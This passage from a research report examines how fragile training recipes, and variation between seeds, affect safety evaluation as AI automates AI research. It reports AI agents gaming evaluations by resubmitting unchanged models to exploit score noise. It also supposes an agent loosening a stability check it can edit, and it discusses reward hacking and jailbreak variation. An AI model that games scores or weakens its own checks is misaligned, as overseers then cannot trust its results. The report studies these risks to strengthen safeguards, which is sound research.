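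The effect of moving the stability boundary probably depends on how close the best learning rate is to it. If the loss is lowest right beside the boundary, instability is limiting the recipe, and a search will benefit from raising the rate when the boundary moves further away. If the loss starts to rise well before runs fail, moving the boundary should increase the margin. Ramasinghe and colleagues compared methods at fixed learning rates, so their results don't show which case applies to architecture warm-up. One could find out by tuning the learning rate separately with and without it, then raising both tuned rates until runs fail.

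A search can also protect the margin with a hard rule, such as rejecting any recipe that fails at twice its learning rate. If higher rates became stable, the search could then raise the learning rate only to half of the new boundary. On the quadratic, this rule would roughly double the length of training. It would do little or no harm to the language models that Wang and colleagues tested, because their best rates were already below half of the boundary.

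The outer loop must not be able to change the stability rule. Sanu and colleagues warn that an outer loop can improve its score "by loosening the problem rather than by improving the design." For example, if the loop could set the maximum allowable stress in a structure, it would raise that limit. An AI agent that edits a training script could likewise loosen a stability check in that script, so the check, the definition of failure and the test seeds should be in files that the agent can't edit.

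### A short test for finished recipes

Even a search that ignores stability while it runs could report three results for the recipe it finally chooses:

| Result | How to measure it | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | Train with 20 seeds that the search never used | 20 |
| Largest learning-rate multiplier survived | Multiply all learning rates by 1.25, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, with three seeds each, and stop at the first failure | Up to 15 |
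| Result at a larger scale | Train a larger model with the final recipe and with the starting recipe | 2 larger runs |

The first two tests take at most 35 runs, or 5% of the compute for a search with 700 trials of the same length. If each trial takes five minutes, the tests take just under three hours. The runs need to be as long as the training runs the recipe is meant for, since some failures appear only after thousands of steps. Twenty seeds are enough to find common failures but not rare ones. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, you need 59 runs without a failure.

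The multiplier should be the largest one below the first failure, even if a higher one works. Measuring it for the starting recipe too would take up to 15 more runs and show whether the search had reduced the margin. The larger models would probably take the most compute, but a developer who plans to use the recipe at that scale will have to train one of them anyway.

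## What fragile recipes would mean for safety as AI automates AI research

A fragile recipe can waste a training run, but it takes a longer argument to show that it could make an AI system unsafe. The argument has four links:

1. Automated research runs many more trials for each one that a person reviews, so risky or lucky recipes have more chances to win.
2. Developers choose recipes on small proxy runs, then use them on large runs that they can't afford to repeat.
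3. AI systems help to tune their successors, so a weakness may carry over from one generation to the next.
4. The resulting models differ in safety-relevant behavior, and the usual checks miss the difference.

The first three links already hold to some extent. Most of the doubt concerns the fourth.

### From many trials to the next model

Safety research provides an example of the first link. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set teams of AI agents to work on reducing problems such as deception in small language models. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. In an earlier Anthropic project, agents worked for a total of 800 hours at about $22 an hour, including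 training costs.

Each winning method in the 2026 study was the best of roughly 150, so its score is biased upward (the optimizer's curse), as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

The second link describes normal practice for language models. Repeating a large run quickly becomes unaffordable. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, cite a study in which each of ten pretraining runs took about 15,000 GPU-hours, for models with only 7 billion parameters. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Post-training then shapes how it responds to users.)

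For the third link, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The agent tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But unlike the agents that rewrite training code, this one could only create training data, not change the training method, so it had little opportunity to move the recipe toward instability.

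A weakness must also survive the next search to carry over. If a recipe sometimes diverges, failed trials can reveal the problem during the next search, but a weakness that doesn't affect the score leaves no such evidence.

### Visible and silent failures

A diverged run is hard to miss because the loss shoots up. It also wastes time and money, so developers tend to find and fix the cause, and they have a reason to test for stability even if they care nothing about safety. Rollbacks like the K2 team's can keep a search from detecting that a recipe is unstable, but they also keep the damage out of the finished model.

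The worse case is a recipe whose runs all reach about the same loss but produce models that differ in honesty or in which harmful requests they refuse. Such differences may barely change the loss, because it averages over all the tokens in ordinary text. Suppose one token in 100,000 decides whether a model refuses a harmful request, and the probability of refusal is 90% in one run and 10% in another. The second run's average loss would be only about 0.00002 higher, roughly a hundredth of the variation between seeds in the experiments by Wang and colleagues.

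An evaluation of one run would then reveal little about the next. If a developer tests the weights it releases well, it doesn't matter how other runs would have turned out. The problem arises when the developer uses evidence from one run to support a claim about another, for example when it picks a safety method by testing it on a small model or retrains a model that passed its tests.

### How much safety behavior varies between runs

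Chang and colleagues made the most thorough measurement. They started with 25 sets of pretraining data and, for each set, three published models with a billion parameters that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals, 20 times. The researchers calculated how often each prompt worked on each model and correlated these rates between models, correcting for sampling noise:

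| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run had a much larger effect on which jailbreaks worked than new data did. Out of 91 attack templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs with different pretraining seeds.

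Fixing the seed barely reduced the variation in which jailbreaks worked. The researchers pretrained one of the models twice more from its original seed, and the correlation among the three runs was only 0.844. The two new runs also shared hardware and software, so the unpredictable order of operations on a GPU was enough to change which jailbreaks worked.

Models differed less in how often they gave in than in which prompts they gave in to. The most effective tenth of prompts on one model worked about 93% as often on a model from another pretraining seed. Even so, someone who compared two datasets by testing one model from each would rank them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers hand-labeled responses from four of the models.

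Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training, also adds variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. They then tested each resulting model on 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. Random sampling of the answers may explain part of this difference. The main result, that fine-tuning made the models less safe, held for every seed.

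Seeds also affect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model harmful on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds each. They rated the models' answers from 0 to 10 for alignment and compared them with those of models trained on secure code. These are the drops in alignment for the five models with a statistically significant effect on at least one seed:

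| Model | First seed | Second seed | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | Both |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | Both |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | Second only |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | Second only |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | Second only |

Counting significant results exaggerates how much the seed mattered. Both seeds lowered alignment in all five models, though the size of the drop differed by up to a factor of three. A researcher who ran only the first seed would have reported two affected models instead of five.

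The evidence is thinner for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outcomes. *Why2Speak* (2026) compares a reward for accuracy with a reward for faithful reasoning, meaning reasoning the model's behavior depends on. With three seeds, the measured dependence was 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 under the accuracy reward, and 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063 under the faithfulness reward. The averages differ by 0.056, but the accuracy runs alone span 0.18. Someone who trained once with each reward could easily be wrong about which one makes reasoning more faithful.

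Small changes to the data can matter too. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found that models learned to reward hack, meaning they exploited flaws in how they were scored instead of doing the task, when as little as 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained such exploits. The behavior resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. A search that mixes training data could include that many exploits by accident.

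Other experiments found much less variation. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests, with two seeds for each of three recipes. The rate of unsafe answers never differed by more than 0.023 between seeds, though the rate of unnecessary refusals differed by up to 0.080. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports three seeds of reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The success rates of its 32-billion-parameter models had a standard deviation below 0.5%, and the balance between wrong answers and programs that ran out of time or memory was also stable. That is reassuring about capability, but the programming experiments didn't measure honesty or refusals.

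### Whether instability plays a part

None of these studies seems to have measured sharpness or a stability margin alongside safety behavior, so there is no direct evidence that runs close to instability vary more than others. Chang and colleagues' reruns suggest that large variation doesn't require a fragile recipe, since it appeared among ordinary published models that had all trained successfully. Training close to instability could still increase the variation, because small disturbances can grow faster there.

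Two of the fine-tuning studies are more relevant to the question because they changed the learning rate. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o at 3% of the default rate, it kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and its alignment dropped by 0.56 points instead of 2.38. A tuner that optimized only task performance would have chosen the default rate, which produced the less safe model.

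But Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the misalignment to training for too long. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, before misalignment appeared. A lower learning rate probably helps in the same way as stopping early, by keeping the weights from moving as far. Both could help even if the default learning rate isn't close to the point where training diverges.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence against the learning-rate schedule having an effect on misalignment separate from its effect on training loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice under several schedules, some of which repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest alignment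 difference among these pairs shrank as they increased the evaluation sample, so most of it was probably noise. In this experiment, training loss was a good guide to how misaligned a model would be.

The two findings are compatible. Task performance can level off while the training loss keeps falling, so two runs may have equal task scores but different losses. A search that recorded the training loss as well as the score might therefore catch some failures that don't show up in the score.

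*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes small reward-hacking experiments that cover a grid of Adam learning rates with ten seeds each. Its map of the results shows only averages over the seeds, but the raw results are public, so someone could check whether results vary more between seeds at the highest learning rates.

A more realistic test would pretrain small models at the best learning rate, half that rate and twice that rate, with several seeds at each, and give them all the same safety training. If instability matters, the jailbreaks that work should differ more between seeds as the learning rate rises. Models with 150 million parameters would be large enough, since Chang and colleagues found the effect of a new pretraining run at that size too. The models compared would need similar losses, because a poorly trained model might refuse less consistently for other reasons.

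### An automated search for safety methods

The same question applies to searches for safety methods, because a method can score well because of one lucky run. Chen and colleagues studied ten failures: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violation, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The search lasted up to 48 hours.

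The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

They then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. This prevents an agent from winning with a method that makes no progress on one of the benchmarks.

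The top method for each failure beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen ones on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where they still worked. They also tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which another AI model invents conversations to provoke bad behavior, and the methods did better than the original model in almost every comparison. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because the researchers didn't use it to select anything.

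According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The comparison was uneven because the 28 human participants had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

Training a larger model means starting a new run, so if a method works again there, its success can't be due entirely to one lucky run. This is better evidence than most of the recipe searches in this report provide. But the main tests changed the questions and the model size, and didn't show how much the winning method's results varied across repeated runs on the same model. The researchers trained each human idea with three seeds, whereas the agents submitted one model per attempt. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

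The capability check was meant to reject any method that clearly harmed general knowledge, mathematics or instruction following, but it missed some damage. Instruction following got worse for all ten winning methods, and for five of them it fell by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops triggered a rejection, because the check used only 200 test prompts and could not detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. A method could therefore trade instruction following for safety up to that limit without penalty, much as a search can use up a stability margin.

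Some agents deliberately exploited noise in the scores. The researchers classed 39 of the 1,601 attempts as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." One lucky re-run reached the top three for its failure, but none became a winning method.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. That argument concerns tasks that are hard to check, unlike the benchmark problems in Chen and colleagues' study. But variation between runs can cause a milder version of the problem on tasks that are easy to check, because a benchmark can correctly measure the one model trained and still give the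 wrong impression of the method.

### Why automation might improve matters

Agents could repeat the winning run with much less compute than the search takes. In Chen and colleagues' setup, training 150 models for 30 minutes each takes 75 GPU-hours. Training the winner ten more times with new seeds would take 5 GPU-hours, adding less than 7% to the training compute. The scoring system could also average all the scores for the same method, so that resubmitting a model would improve the estimate instead of giving the agent another chance to win.

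Human researchers set a low standard for comparison. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run experiments on fine-tuning and safety only once because of the cost. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 2021 analysis of an Atari games benchmark, which found that when researchers compared algorithms using five runs per game, a change that did nothing would appear to help more than half the time.

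Automation therefore spreads an existing weakness rather than creating a new one. Its effect depends largely on how developers use the extra capacity. If they use all of it to test new candidates, selection becomes more extreme and each winner is less trustworthy. Using even a tenth of it to rerun the leading candidates could make automated research more reliable than most human work, at least for methods that take little compute to run.

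That solution is much harder to apply to pretraining, where Chang and colleagues found the larger differences. A developer can repeat post-training many times on one base model, and Chang and colleagues' results suggest that most jailbreak findings would carry over between those runs. A new base model needs its own tests, even if it is trained with the same data and recipe as the last one.

### Whether outside testing would reach the recipe

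Outside oversight could cover the training recipe as well as the finished model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded in AI companies. He writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on "how carefully it is trained", but his list of principles doesn't mention recipes.

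Tests of the finished model are the right way to judge the weights a company plans to release, but they can't show how the next run would turn out or how many failed runs came before this one. Embedded evaluators with the "employee-like access" that Amodei wants for them would be better able to find out. They could ask how many trials and seeds led to each recipe or safety method, which runs the company discarded, and whether anyone had measured the stability margin.
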